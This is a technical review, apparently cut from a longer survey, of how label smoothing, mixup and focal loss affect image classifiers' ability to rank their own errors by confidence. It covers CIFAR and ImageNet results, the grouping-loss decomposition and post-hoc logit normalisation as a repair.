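The same paper contains results for RegMixup, a variant that adds the mixup loss to the ordinary training loss. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, RegMixup lowered the AURC from 9.5 to 7.9 thousandths, but raised the FPR95 from 43% to 51% and slightly lowered the AUROC. A larger share of its errors pass the lenient threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, but errors raise the error rate less among its most confident predictions. Users who reject few predictions could therefore reasonably choose a different training method from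 users who reject many.

### Mixup's higher accuracy can make up for its worse ranking

On CIFAR-100, mixup often lowered the AURC, which seems to indicate better selective classification. The table compares the baseline with mixup. AURC and E-AURC are again in thousandths, and NAURC is derived from them.

| Study and network | AURC | E-AURC | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, ResNet110 | 93.90 → 95.03 | 50.88 → 57.57 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
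| 2022, WideResNet | 51.97 → 50.54 | 30.18 → 32.00 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| 2022, DenseNet | 67.41 → 64.84 | 35.82 → 37.06 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| 2022, ConvMixer | 76.96 → 70.87 | 41.20 → 39.38 | 0.19 → 0.19 |
| 2024, ResNet110 | 89.05 → 87.39 | 49.71 → 53.38 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| 2024, WideResNet | 46.84 → 46.91 | 27.01 → 29.84 | 0.16 → 0.19 |
| 2024, DenseNet | 66.11 → 63.76 | 37.25 → 37.30 | 0.18 → 0.19 |

The AURC falls in five of the seven rows because mixup makes the networks more accurate. In the 2024 study, mixup raised accuracy by 1.8 points for ResNet110 and WideResNet and by 0.9 points for DenseNet. The E-AURC, which removes part of the effect of accuracy, gets worse in six rows. It improves only for ConvMixer, whose NAURC is practically unchanged, so the gain comes from fewer errors and not from a better ranking by confidence.

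For somebody choosing a classifier, the AURC arguably matters most here, since fewer errors are welcome whatever the reason. Mixup did no harm to the AURC or improved it slightly for most of these networks on CIFAR-100, but it made the two compact networks worse. Their AURC rose from 90.0 to 93.8 for MobileNet-v2 and from 109.9 to 114.2 for EfficientNet, and judging by the figures, both also became less accurate.

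The small drops in AUROC on CIFAR-100 are weak evidence of worse ranking. The drops were 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1 points in the 2024 study, and *OpenMix* gives standard deviations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 for the same mixup results. A gain in accuracy can also lower the AUROC without changing how predictions are ranked by confidence. If mixup corrects errors that already had low confidence, the remaining errors are the more confident ones, so the AUROC falls.

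This objection does not work for CIFAR-10. Correcting an error while leaving every score unchanged can only lower the AURC. In the 2024 study, mixup made all three networks more accurate on CIFAR-10 but raised their AURC, so it must have ranked their predictions worse. The evidence is strong for ResNet110 and DenseNet but weak for WideResNet, whose AURC rose only from 4.8 to 5.3 thousandths, with a standard deviation of 2.0 over the mixup runs.

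### Focal loss comes close to the baseline

In the 2022 study, focal loss never beat the baseline's average AUROC. In the 2024 study, it did so once, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet110 (90.66% against 90.13%). It scored lower than the baseline on WideResNet (92.20% against 93.14%) and DenseNet (92.74% against 93.14%). The 0.53-point gain on ResNet110 is about as large as the baseline's standard deviation of 0.46 points.

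Lower accuracy may also have contributed to the focal-loss network's win, because it was 0.4 points less accurate than the baseline. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding and colleagues constructed an example from a DenseNet's 10,000 predictions on CIFAR-10. Turning the 20 least confident correct predictions into errors raised the AUROC from 93.7% to 94.2%, and turning 100 into errors raised it to 95.8%. Real networks differ in more than their least confident predictions, but the example shows that a few extra low-confidence errors could account for a gain of half a point.

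The 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues also shows that calibration can improve greatly while the ranking barely changes. On CIFAR-100, focal loss reduced the ECE of ResNet110 from 15.0% to 5.7% and that of DenseNet from 8.0% to 1.4%. Their AUROC fell by 0.3 and 0.1 points respectively, so the better calibrated networks were slightly worse at detecting errors.

### Temperature scaling does not reproduce the harm

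Label smoothing might worsen the ranking simply because it makes the probabilities less extreme. Temperature scaling can be used to test this, since it also makes them less extreme but does not change the trained network. Zhu and colleagues fitted the temperature on held-out images and applied it to the baseline networks. The AUROC fell by 0.9 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 0.6 points on CIFAR-100.

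They then chose the temperature that gave the best error detection on the test images, which no real user could do. Even this raised the AUROC by no more than 0.24 points. So calibrating a network after training does not help it detect errors, and may hurt slightly. But label smoothing lowered the AUROC of the same CIFAR-10 networks by about 8 to 9 points, so most of its harm must come from what the network learns during training.

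Good calibration does not have to come at the expense of ranking, as Zhu and colleagues pointed out. Their training method, which looks for solutions that are insensitive to small changes in the weights, improved both on CIFAR-10.

### Earlier signs and independent replications

Ding and colleagues had argued in 2019 that calibration and selective classification need not improve together. They proved that a score can be perfect for both only if it is 1 for every correct prediction and 0 for every wrong one, and inferred that a network of limited ability must trade one off against the other. The proof does not establish this trade-off, because a network that cannot be perfect at both could still improve at both.

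Their experiments gave an early practical sign that error detection can improve without better calibration. They varied the depth of DenseNet from 10 to 100 layers and the width of WideResNet, then measured selective classification and calibration on the CIFAR datasets. Larger networks had a clearly better AURC, while calibration after temperature scaling hardly changed with size. They did not test label smoothing, mixup or focal loss, so the harm these methods can do to error detection remained unknown.

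The repeated results in the 2022 study, *OpenMix* and the 2024 extension come from one research group, and the last two papers share many of their figures. They are therefore weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. Xia and colleagues tested label smoothing independently by training a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100. Their risk–coverage curves also showed worse selective classification with label smoothing than with cross-entropy.

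Xia and colleagues also tried label smoothing on small two-class tabular datasets. They used a very strong setting, α = 0.6, which gives the true class a target of 0.7 and the other class 0.3. As in the image experiments, the networks trained with cross-entropy got much closer to zero selective risk than those trained with label smoothing, but the overall effect of label smoothing seemed weaker.

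*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) tested mixup on a related task, recognising images unlike those in the training data. Mixup lowered the AUROC of the MSP by an average of 3.6 points, whereas Thulasidasan and colleagues had found gains in similar tests. But mixup raised the AUROC by 2.5 points with a score that uses the distance to the nearest training examples. These results show that mixup's effect on a confidence ranking can depend on the score used, but they cannot confirm that it makes a network's own errors harder to detect.

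## The first explanation: easy and hard examples look alike, 2019 to 2024

The earliest explanation of the harm is that label smoothing, mixup and focal loss lower a network's confidence on everything, and so erase the differences between easy and hard images. A confidence score can rank errors lowest only if it varies with difficulty. The idea developed from a 2019 study of a different problem, three years before Zhu and colleagues measured the harm to error detection.

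### Tight clusters in the last hidden layer

In its last hidden layer, an image classifier turns each image into a vector of numbers, x. Each class k has a weight vector wₖ, which Müller and colleagues call its template, and the logit for the class is the product x·wₖ. They pointed out that the logit also measures distance, because

‖x − wₖ‖² = x·x − 2x·wₖ + wₖ·wₖ

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and the last is usually about the same, so the class with the largest logit is the one whose template lies nearest. Label smoothing encourages a fixed gap between the true class's logit and each of the others, so it encourages each image to lie near the template of its own class and equally far from the templates of all other classes.

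To check whether trained networks look like this, Müller and colleagues picked three classes, found the plane through their templates and projected images onto it. Without label smoothing, the training images of each class formed a broad cluster. With α = 0.1 the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. The pattern appeared in three different networks, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

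The width of a cluster carries information. One ImageNet plot showed toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a kind of fish. In the ordinary network, the images spread continuously between the fish and the dogs, so one could in principle measure how much a particular poodle resembled a tench. This gradation virtually disappeared with label smoothing. Much of what makes an image hard to classify is its resemblance to another class, so losing this information matters for error detection too.

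Müller and colleagues also measured this loss of information. They took 300 aeroplanes and 300 dogs from CIFAR-10's training set, applied random crops and flips, and estimated how much the difference between the aeroplane and dog logits reveals about which of the 600 images the network was given. The maximum is ln 600, or about 6.4, and the value would be ln 2, or about 0.7, if the difference revealed only the class. The estimate rose early in training and then declined, especially with label smoothing, and late in training it stayed only slightly above ln 2 because the logit difference had become nearly the same for all images of a class.

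They were concerned with distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without label smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Label smoothing lowered the teacher's error to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%. The student benefits from small differences in the teacher's probabilities from one image to another, and label smoothing had removed most of them.

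*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) repeated the visualisation and also found tight clusters, but it reported that label smoothing moves the clusters of similar classes further apart, which makes those classes easier to distinguish. Zhu and colleagues later cited this paper for the claim that label smoothing erases information about how hard each image is, although the paper's passage on clusters is about similarity between classes and does not measure hardness directly.

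### The confidence ceiling

The clusters become so tight because of the smoothed labels. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, every training image has the same target confidence of 0.9001, whether it is a clear photograph or a confusing one. A network that fits these targets perfectly therefore gives every training image the same confidence.

One-hot labels also set the same target for every image, but no network can reach it, so confidence keeps rising during training, and it rises further for easy images than for hard ones. At the end of training, an easy image might have a confidence of 0.9999 and a hard one 0.98, so confidence still ranks them by difficulty. With smoothed labels, the easy image's confidence stops at 0.9001, because going higher would raise its loss, and the hard image's confidence can reach the same level before training ends.

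*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) similarly argues that images in the standard benchmarks are rarely ambiguous, so the soft labels used in both label smoothing and mixup train a network to be less confident on training images even when it is right. Its experiments used ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. On CIFAR-10, more label smoothing worsened the ensembles' calibration, particularly from α = 0.2 upwards. This supports the claim that soft labels can lower confidence too much, but it does not test the ranking of predictions by confidence.

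The ceiling also applies directly only to training images, while error detection takes place on new ones. In Müller and colleagues' plots, one CIFAR-100 class formed a very tight cluster on the training set, but its validation images spread towards the centre of the triangle and covered the full range of confidences. A label-smoothed network therefore still gives different confidences to new images. The explanation works only if these differences follow difficulty less closely than they do in an ordinary network.

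### Confidence on right and wrong predictions

Zhu and colleagues (2022) plotted ResNet110's confidence on CIFAR-10's test images in two histograms, one for right predictions and one for wrong ones. The histograms overlapped more with label smoothing than with the baseline. The calibration methods also clearly reduced the average confidence of right predictions during training. Mixup and label smoothing lowered the overall ECE but raised the ECE of the right predictions alone. The researchers concluded that the methods make right predictions underconfident.

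Only the overlap directly concerns ranking. Right predictions have 100% accuracy in every bin, so their ECE is 1 minus their average confidence and gives no further information. This ECE is also above zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier. In the ten-prediction example, the constant score of 0.8 has an overall ECE of 0 but an ECE of 0.2 on the eight right predictions.

Any method that corrects overconfidence is likely to lower the confidence of many right predictions, because it cannot be limited to the wrong ones. Temperature scaling does this too, yet it harmed the ranking far less than label smoothing did. Lower confidence on right predictions therefore cannot explain the harm by itself.

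Zhu and colleagues argue more generally that calibration and error detection require different distributions of confidence. Calibration is best when a fraction c of the predictions made with confidence c are right, whereas error detection is best when confidence completely separates right predictions from wrong ones. In their view, the calibration methods improve calibration by lowering confidence across the whole set of images, and the loss of information about how hard each image is then mixes right and wrong predictions in the confidence ranking.

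### Calibration loss and grouping loss

In their 2024 extension, Zhu and colleagues state this argument in terms of proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities. The logarithmic loss (cross-entropy with one-hot labels) is strictly proper, meaning only the true probabilities minimize the expected loss. Focal loss is not strictly proper, but one can still use the logarithmic loss to evaluate a network trained with focal loss or any other method.

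The decomposition uses three sets of probabilities for each image:

- s, the probabilities that the network outputs
- c, the actual class frequencies among all images that receive the output s
- q, the true class probabilities for this particular image

If y is the one-hot label and d(a, b) is the extra expected loss from forecasting a when b is true, the average logarithmic loss is

E[d(s, c)] + E[d(c, q)] + E[d(q, y)]

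The first term is the calibration loss, which is zero if the network's probabilities match the observed frequencies. The second is the grouping loss, which arises when images with different true probabilities receive the same output. The third is irreducible, because the outcome is uncertain even when the true probabilities are known.

Suppose half the images are easy and half are hard. The network's prediction is right with probability 0.95 on each easy image and 0.65 on each hard one, for an average of 0.80. The table shows the losses for four ways of assigning confidence when we count only whether the prediction is right.

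| Confidence on easy images | Confidence on hard images | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Total loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Lowering the confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 on every image removes the calibration loss but leaves the grouping loss unchanged. Every image still has the same score, so the score cannot be used to rank them. Zhu and colleagues think calibration methods can in the same way improve calibration without improving ranking. They attribute the harm to an increase in grouping loss, because the methods give the same confidence to images that an ordinary network would have told apart.

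The last row shows a limit of the decomposition. The network separates the two groups perfectly, so its grouping loss is zero, but it ranks them in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a score which discriminates well may still give high confidence to errors and low confidence to correct predictions. The grouping loss can therefore show when a score lumps easy and hard images together, but not when it ranks errors above correct predictions.

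### How well the grouping loss has been measured

Zhu and colleagues judged from confidence histograms of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 that label smoothing had increased the grouping loss. They compared the estimated density of predictions with a confidence of 0.95 for the baseline and for label smoothing.

This estimate is weak because it covers only one network and one confidence level, 0.95, which may also be the target that label smoothing sets. In their formula, the true class's target is 1 minus the smoothing strength, so the strength of 0.05 used in their 2022 study gives a target of exactly 0.95. Label-smoothed predictions would cluster there, while a baseline network's confidence can keep rising towards 1.

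A more basic difficulty is that the grouping loss depends on the true probability for each image, which a histogram cannot show. If 5% of the predictions at a confidence of 0.95 are wrong, the histogram has the same bars in two different cases. Every image in the group may have a true probability of 0.95, which makes the grouping loss zero, or 95% of the images may be certain to be right and the rest certain to be wrong, which makes it large.

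Comparing two networks on the same test set avoids part of this difficulty, because the irreducible loss is the same for both. If recalibration removed all of the calibration loss from each network, any remaining difference in logarithmic loss would be a difference in grouping loss. Müller and colleagues came close to this comparison with their English–German translation models. They varied the temperature of both models, and the one trained without label smoothing had the lower logarithmic loss at every setting. A higher grouping loss in the smoothed model would produce this result. But temperature scaling may not remove all of the calibration loss, especially from a model trained to leave a little probability on each of about 30,000 possible words. The result also concerns the probabilities of all the words, not just the confidence in the predicted one.

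In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks: Do Not Be Afraid of Overconfidence* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang found that when a training method calibrates a network by avoiding overconfident outputs, the network's calibration is harder to improve further with temperature scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues' figures for label smoothing fit this pattern, since the ordinary network with temperature scaling was better calibrated in all eleven of their comparisons.

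If label smoothing had only divided all the logits by a constant, a suitable temperature would exactly reverse this, and the two networks would end up equally well calibrated. The result therefore suggests that these methods do something more complicated than shrink the logits, such as removing differences between images. But the result concerns calibration, and a network can be hard to recalibrate with a single constant even if its ranking is good.

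### A separate measure of ranking error

The 2025 analysis by Rabanser and Papernot has a measure that handles a reversed ranking correctly. They show that the gap between a classifier's accuracy at a given coverage and that of a perfect ranking is at most the sum of several terms. One term, the ranking error, is the average true chance of being right among the inputs the classifier should accept, minus the same average among those it does accept.

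The ranking error distinguishes a network whose confidence no longer ranks images from one whose confidence ranks them in reverse. In the two-group example at 50% coverage, the classifier should accept the easy images, on which it is right with probability 0.95. If its confidence is the same for every image, it accepts a random half, on which its average accuracy is 0.80, so the ranking error is 0.15. If its confidence is reversed, it accepts the hard images, on which its accuracy is 0.65, so the ranking error is 0.30.

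This analysis supports the view that calibration and ranking are separate, since recalibrating without changing the order of the scores leaves the ranking error unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on both CIFAR sets and on photographs of cars also support this view. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE but barely changed the gap, while averaging five separately trained networks improved both.

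However, they did not test label smoothing, mixup or focal loss. They list mixup among ways to make a classifier more accurate, and note that mixup and focal loss affect accuracy and ranking together, so a change in the gap is hard to attribute to one cause. Their work therefore supports the distinction Zhu and colleagues rely on, but not the claim that these methods increase the ranking error.

Another of their experiments suggests how to test that claim. They trained a small second network to predict a classifier's errors from the values in its last hidden layer, and compared these predictions with the classifier's confidence. For ordinary networks, the second network's advantage over the classifier's confidence hardly grew during training on CIFAR-10 but grew considerably on CIFAR-100. So the hidden layer contained information about errors that the MSP left out. The same test on a label-smoothed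 network would help show whether that information is gone from the hidden layer or only missing from the MSP.

### What erasure explains and where it falls short

A common ceiling would squeeze predictions together at the top of the ranking, which is where the harm appears. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing hardly changed how many of ResNet110's errors passed a lenient threshold, but those that passed ranked much higher. A ceiling may also help to explain why the harm is larger on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. The networks are much more accurate on CIFAR-10, so a larger share of the test images probably resemble well-fitted training images and end up near the ceiling.

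The size of the harm also fits this explanation. Suppose label smoothing had erased all order among the predictions above the threshold that accepts 95% of the right ones. An error above that threshold would outrank the 5% of right predictions below it and, on average, half of the other 95%, or 52.5% in total. The actual figure is between 34% and 40% with label smoothing and between 14% and 21% for the baseline. The harm is therefore roughly half of what complete erasure would cause, so partial erasure could account for it.

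Focal loss is hard to reconcile with the broader claim that lower confidence in general makes errors harder to detect. It reduced ResNet110's ECE on CIFAR-10 more than mixup did, but hardly changed the AUROC. Focal loss sets no ceiling on confidence below 1. The loss keeps falling as confidence rises, though very slowly at high confidence, so easy images can keep higher confidence than hard ones. The small harm from focal loss therefore fits the ceiling explanation better than the broader one. Mixup fits neither explanation neatly, because its target confidence changes from one blend to the next.

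The more serious gap is that compression can leave the order of the scores unchanged. If an image belongs to its most likely class with true probability P, the smoothed loss is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of (1 − α)P + α/K. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, true probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60 become 0.8911 and 0.5401, which are closer together but in the same order. Compression harms error detection only if the remaining differences no longer follow difficulty. The tight clusters are not evidence of this, because they consist of training images, nearly all of which the network classifies correctly.

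The clusters also don't explain why a wrong prediction on a new image would reach the confidence ceiling. We might expect an image that resembles two classes to fall between their clusters and get low confidence. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* describes a wider separation between similar classes, which could leave fewer images in between and put more errors inside the wrong cluster, but the paper does not test this. Erasing information could, by itself, at worst make the ranking of predictions by confidence random. A fuller explanation has to show why label smoothing lowers the confidence of some correct predictions more than that of wrong ones.

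## Accurate pretrained classifiers with poor rankings, and their repair after training, 2023 to 2024

Unlike Zhu and colleagues, who trained their own networks, two large studies tested pretrained classifiers that anyone can download. They found that some of the most accurate ones rank their predictions badly by confidence. The later study also repaired most of the poor rankings by computing a different confidence score from the same logits. This limits how much the loss of information can explain, because no new score could have separated likely errors from likely successes if training had erased everything that distinguishes them.

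### A survey of 523 classifiers

Galil and colleagues used the MSP as the confidence score to test 523 ImageNet classifiers from torchvision and timm, another public library of image models. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. It was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.03.

EfficientNet-V2-XL had the lowest AUROC. It classifies about 86% of ImageNet's test images correctly, but its accuracy never rises above 95%, however many predictions the user rejects. The best rankings came from a group of vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. One ViT was 95% accurate when the user kept 80% of its predictions and 99% accurate when the user kept 47%.

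A less accurate classifier can therefore be the better choice. ViT-B/32-SAM is only about 74% accurate, but it exceeds 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, so a user who requires 95% accuracy can use it but not EfficientNet-V2-XL. EfficientNet-V2-XL nevertheless has the better AURC, because it makes far fewer errors at high coverage. Galil and colleagues recommend that users who know what accuracy they need should compare classifiers by the coverage each offers at that accuracy.

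Training methods were compared using pairs of models with the same architecture and training except for one method. Distillation improved the AUROC in almost every pair, even when the teacher ranked its own predictions much worse than the student did. Distillation usually replaces one-hot labels with soft ones, as label smoothing does, but the teacher's labels differ from image to image. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, slightly lowered the AUROC.

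The relation between accuracy and ranking also depended on the type of network. Among 31 ViTs from the best group, the more accurate models tended to have a higher AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Among 15 versions of EfficientNet-V2, the correlation was −0.70, so the more accurate versions tended to have a lower AUROC.

### How one temperature can reorder the predictions

Galil and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to each model, using 5,000 images to fit the temperature and 45,000 for testing. Scaling raised the AUROC of most models but lowered that of others. Models tended to improve if their fitted temperature was below 1, which makes the probabilities more extreme, and to get worse if it was above 1. This probably explains why temperature scaling lowered the AUROC of Zhu and colleagues' baseline networks, which were overconfident and so would normally need a temperature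 above 1.

The MSP depends on how far the max logit z₁ leads the logit zⱼ of each rival class. At temperature T, it is

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−(z₁ − zⱼ)/T))

where the sum runs over all the rivals. With only two classes, there is one rival, and a larger lead gives a larger MSP at any temperature, so the order of the inputs never changes. With more classes, the temperature determines how much the distant rivals count compared with the close ones.

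The formula explains the reversal in the ten-class example. On the first input, the max logit leads one close rival by 1, and on the second, it leads nine distant rivals by 3. At T = 1, the close rival adds 0.37 to the sum and the nine distant ones add 0.45 together, so the first input ranks higher. At T = 0.5, the close rival adds 0.14 and the distant ones add only 0.02, so the second input ranks higher. At very low temperatures, only the closest rival matters, and the MSP ranks inputs by the gap between their two largest logits.

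A low temperature can make a large difference on ImageNet, where there are 999 classes besides the predicted one. If a network gives too much probability to classes that are plainly wrong, a low temperature reduces their influence on the ranking.

Researchers usually fit the temperature by maximising the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out images. Cattelan and Silva instead tried every temperature from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the lowest AURC on the held-out images. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the NAURC was 0.440 with the ordinary MSP, 0.351 with the temperature fitted for likelihood and 0.196 with the one fitted for AURC.

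The temperature that gives the best ranking usually does not give the best calibration. In Cattelan and Silva's ImageNet results, the temperature chosen by likelihood reduced the ECE from 13.1% to 3.0%, but the one chosen by AURC reduced it only to 10.4%. An operator who needs both good ranking and good calibration can use the AURC temperature to decide which predictions to accept and the likelihood temperature to report their probabilities.

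### Post-hoc logit normalisation

Cattelan and Silva's most successful method does without the softmax. It takes a trained network and a set of labelled images that the network has not seen in training, and works as follows:

1. For each image, subtract the mean of the logits, μ, from every logit.
2. Divide the results by their p-norm, which is (Σₖ |zₖ − μ|^p)^(1/p).
3. Use the largest of the resulting numbers as the confidence score.
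4. Repeat this for several values of p, and keep the value with the lowest AURC on the labelled images.
5. Compare the new score with the MSP on the same images, and keep the MSP if the new score brings no real gain.

In one formula, the score is

s = maxₖ (zₖ − μ) / (Σₖ |zₖ − μ|^p)^(1/p)

These steps change only the order in which a selective classifier accepts the network's predictions. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so the predictions and their accuracy don't change.

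For example, an image with logits 8, 7, 1, 0 and −1 has a mean logit of 3, so its centred logits are 5, 4, −2, −3 and −4. With p = 4, the norm is about 5.93 and the score is 5/5.93, or 0.84. Another image has logits 7, 1, −1, −3 and −4, which already have a mean of zero. Its norm is about 7.24 and its score is 0.97, higher because no other logit is close to the predicted class's logit.

The score does not depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling all five logits of the first image would leave its score at 0.84 but raise its MSP from 0.73 to 0.88. Centring also makes the score independent of any constant added to all the logits. The logarithms of the softmax probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant, so the method also works for a user who can see only the probabilities. For most of the models that Cattelan and Silva tested, centring made little difference because the logits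 already had a mean close to zero.

They took the idea from LogitNorm, a training loss that divides the logits by their 2-norm to prevent overconfidence. As a repair after training, a p larger than 2 works much better. Over 84 classifiers, p = 2 lowered the NAURC by 0.015 on average, compared with 0.068 for p = 5 and 0.069 when they chose the best p for each model. These averages count an improvement of 0.01 or less as zero, because the user would then keep the MSP. A fixed p of 5 would give nearly the full benefit, but the user still needs some labelled images to find out whether the MSP is better.

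### Results on 84 classifiers

The 84 models were all of torchvision's ImageNet classifiers and some from timm, mainly ones that Galil and colleagues had singled out. Cattelan and Silva tuned each score on 5,000 images, tested it on another 45,000, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table shows the NAURC of selected models. The last column shows the NAURC after normalisation, before any fallback to the MSP.

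| Model | Accuracy | MSP | Temperature for likelihood | Temperature for AURC | Post-hoc normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16-384 (timm) | 87.1% | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.202 |
| ViT-L/16 (torchvision) | 79.7% | 0.225 | 0.215 | 0.185 | 0.166 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 0.322 | 0.211 | 0.184 | 0.168 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 81.6% | 0.359 | 0.229 | 0.186 | 0.167 |
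| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 | 0.169 |

Normalisation lowered the NAURC of EfficientNet-V2-XL by 62% and raised its AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87. With the MSP, no threshold brought this network's error rate down to 2%, and at low coverage the error rate rose as coverage fell further. With the normalised score, the network reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage, compared with 61.9% coverage for ViT-L/16-384 with its ordinary MSP.

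VGG16's MSP, by contrast, already ranked the predictions well, and normalisation made the ranking worse. Neither temperature brought a noticeable gain. This is why the fifth step matters. Of the 84 models, 58 gained more than 0.01 from normalisation, and the other 26 would keep the MSP.

Simpler scores also achieved much of the improvement. The gap between the two largest logits, which needs no tuning, lowered the NAURC by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.069 for normalisation. Temperature scaling lowered it by 0.058 when tuned for AURC and by 0.037 when tuned for likelihood. The MSP at its usual temperature was therefore a poor choice for many of these networks.

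The NAURC of the 84 models ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 with the MSP, and from about 0.15 to 0.23 after the repair. With the repaired score, the more accurate models generally had better rankings, and ordering the models by AURC gave almost the same result as ordering them by accuracy. Part of that agreement is automatic because the AURC depends on accuracy, but the narrower NAURC range shows that the rankings also became more similar in quality. A user who repairs the score can therefore choose a classifier mainly by its accuracy.

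The method also needs little labelled data. On ImageNet, fewer than 500 images, or less than one for every two classes, were enough to come close to the best result. When the tuning set was cut from 5,000 images to 500, the average gain from normalisation fell from 0.069 to 0.067, while the gain from tuning the temperature for AURC fell from 0.058 to 0.052. Cattelan and Silva attribute the difference to the small number of settings tried for normalisation. They tested only the whole numbers from 0 to 10 for p, whereas a search over hundreds of temperatures is more likely to pick one that happens to suit a small sample.

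### When the images change

In practice, classifiers often receive images that differ from those used to tune them. Cattelan and Silva, in *On selective classification under distribution shift*, asked whether ImageNet classifiers' errors can still be detected on such images. In their 84-model study, they chose p on ordinary ImageNet images and then tested the scores on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C. ImageNetV2 is a new collection of photographs gathered in the same way as the original test set. ImageNet-C contains the original test images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity.

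Models that gained from normalisation on ImageNet gained by similar amounts on ImageNetV2. All the rankings were worse on the new images, but only by about as much as expected from the drop in accuracy.

For ResNet-50, Cattelan and Silva calculated how many images the network could answer while keeping the 80.8% accuracy that it has on ordinary images.

| Test images | Accuracy on all images | Coverage with the MSP | Coverage with temperature for AURC | Coverage with normalisation |
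|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-C, second level | 58.9% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% |

The gains are useful but modest compared with those on ordinary images, where normalisation almost halved this network's NAURC. The coverages also assume a threshold that suits the changed images. An operator who keeps the old threshold may get a different error rate, and finding a new threshold requires labelled examples of those images.

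### Label smoothing and mixup as suspects

Normalisation helped the less confident networks, contrary to Cattelan and Silva's expectation that it would work by correcting overconfidence. Networks that gave many predictions an MSP above 0.999 mostly ranked them well already. Cattelan and Silva concluded that underconfidence may be the problem and named label smoothing and mixup as "natural suspects", because both create soft labels and Zhu and colleagues had already found them harmful.

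Xia and colleagues object that probabilities can be too low on average without harming the ranking. Low confidence explains a bad ranking only if it affects correct predictions more than wrong ones, and Cattelan and Silva did not show that it does.

Xia and colleagues nevertheless agree that label smoothing is a likely part of the cause. They found it in the released training code of models such as EfficientNet-V2, Swin and ConvNeXt, and observe that these models rank their predictions poorly and gain from normalisation. The NAURC of the four ConvNeXt models, for example, falls from about 0.30 to 0.16, while none of the eight VGG networks gains. But ConvNeXt and VGG differ in architecture and the rest of their training as well as in their labels. Xia and colleagues also did not check the training of every model in the two studies.

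Comparisons within one family of networks make architecture a less likely explanation. For torchvision's four MNASNet models, from narrowest to widest, the NAURC with the MSP is 0.22, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.33, so it does not consistently rise or fall with size or accuracy. Applying the repair where it helps gives 0.20, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.18. Similarly, normalisation helps ResNet-50 a great deal but does not help ResNet-18 or ResNet-34. Torchvision's ResNet-50 is 80.8% accurate, while the one that Zhu and colleagues trained with ordinary cross-entropy reached 76.1%, which suggests that torchvision used a stronger training recipe. Such a recipe usually changes many things at once, so the comparison does not show which change damaged the ranking.

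The ViTs in Galil and colleagues' survey illustrate the difficulty best. Galil and colleagues compared the settings of seven training recipes, three of which produced excellent rankings. One was the original ViT recipe. Another came from Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, who pretrained ViTs on ImageNet-21k with varying amounts of augmentation and regularisation. The third used no pretraining and trained with SAM, an optimiser that looks for solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights. The table shows some of the settings from the survey.

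| Recipe | Label smoothing | Mixup | CutMix | Dropout | Batch size | Excellent ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 0.1 (disputed) | No | No | Yes | 4,096 | Yes |
| Steiner and colleagues | 0.1 (disputed) | Varies | No | Yes | 4,096 | Yes |
| ViT with SAM | 0.1 (disputed) | No | No | Yes | 4,096 | Yes |
| DeiT | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | No | 1,024 | No |
| DeiT III | No | 0.8 | 1.0 | No | 2,048 | No |
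| DeiT III with pretraining | 0.1 | No | 1.0 | No | 2,048 | No |
| Torchvision | 0.11 | 0.2 | 1.0 | No | 512 | No |

Galil and colleagues concluded that settings such as label smoothing do not seem to matter much here, since the best and the worst recipes share them. They considered batch size the only remaining possible explanation, but doubted that it could account for such a large gap. Two other settings in their table separate the recipes equally well: the three successful recipes use dropout but not CutMix, while the other four use CutMix but not dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area, so it softens labels much as mixup does. With only seven recipes and more than twenty settings, some of these patterns could easily be coincidences.

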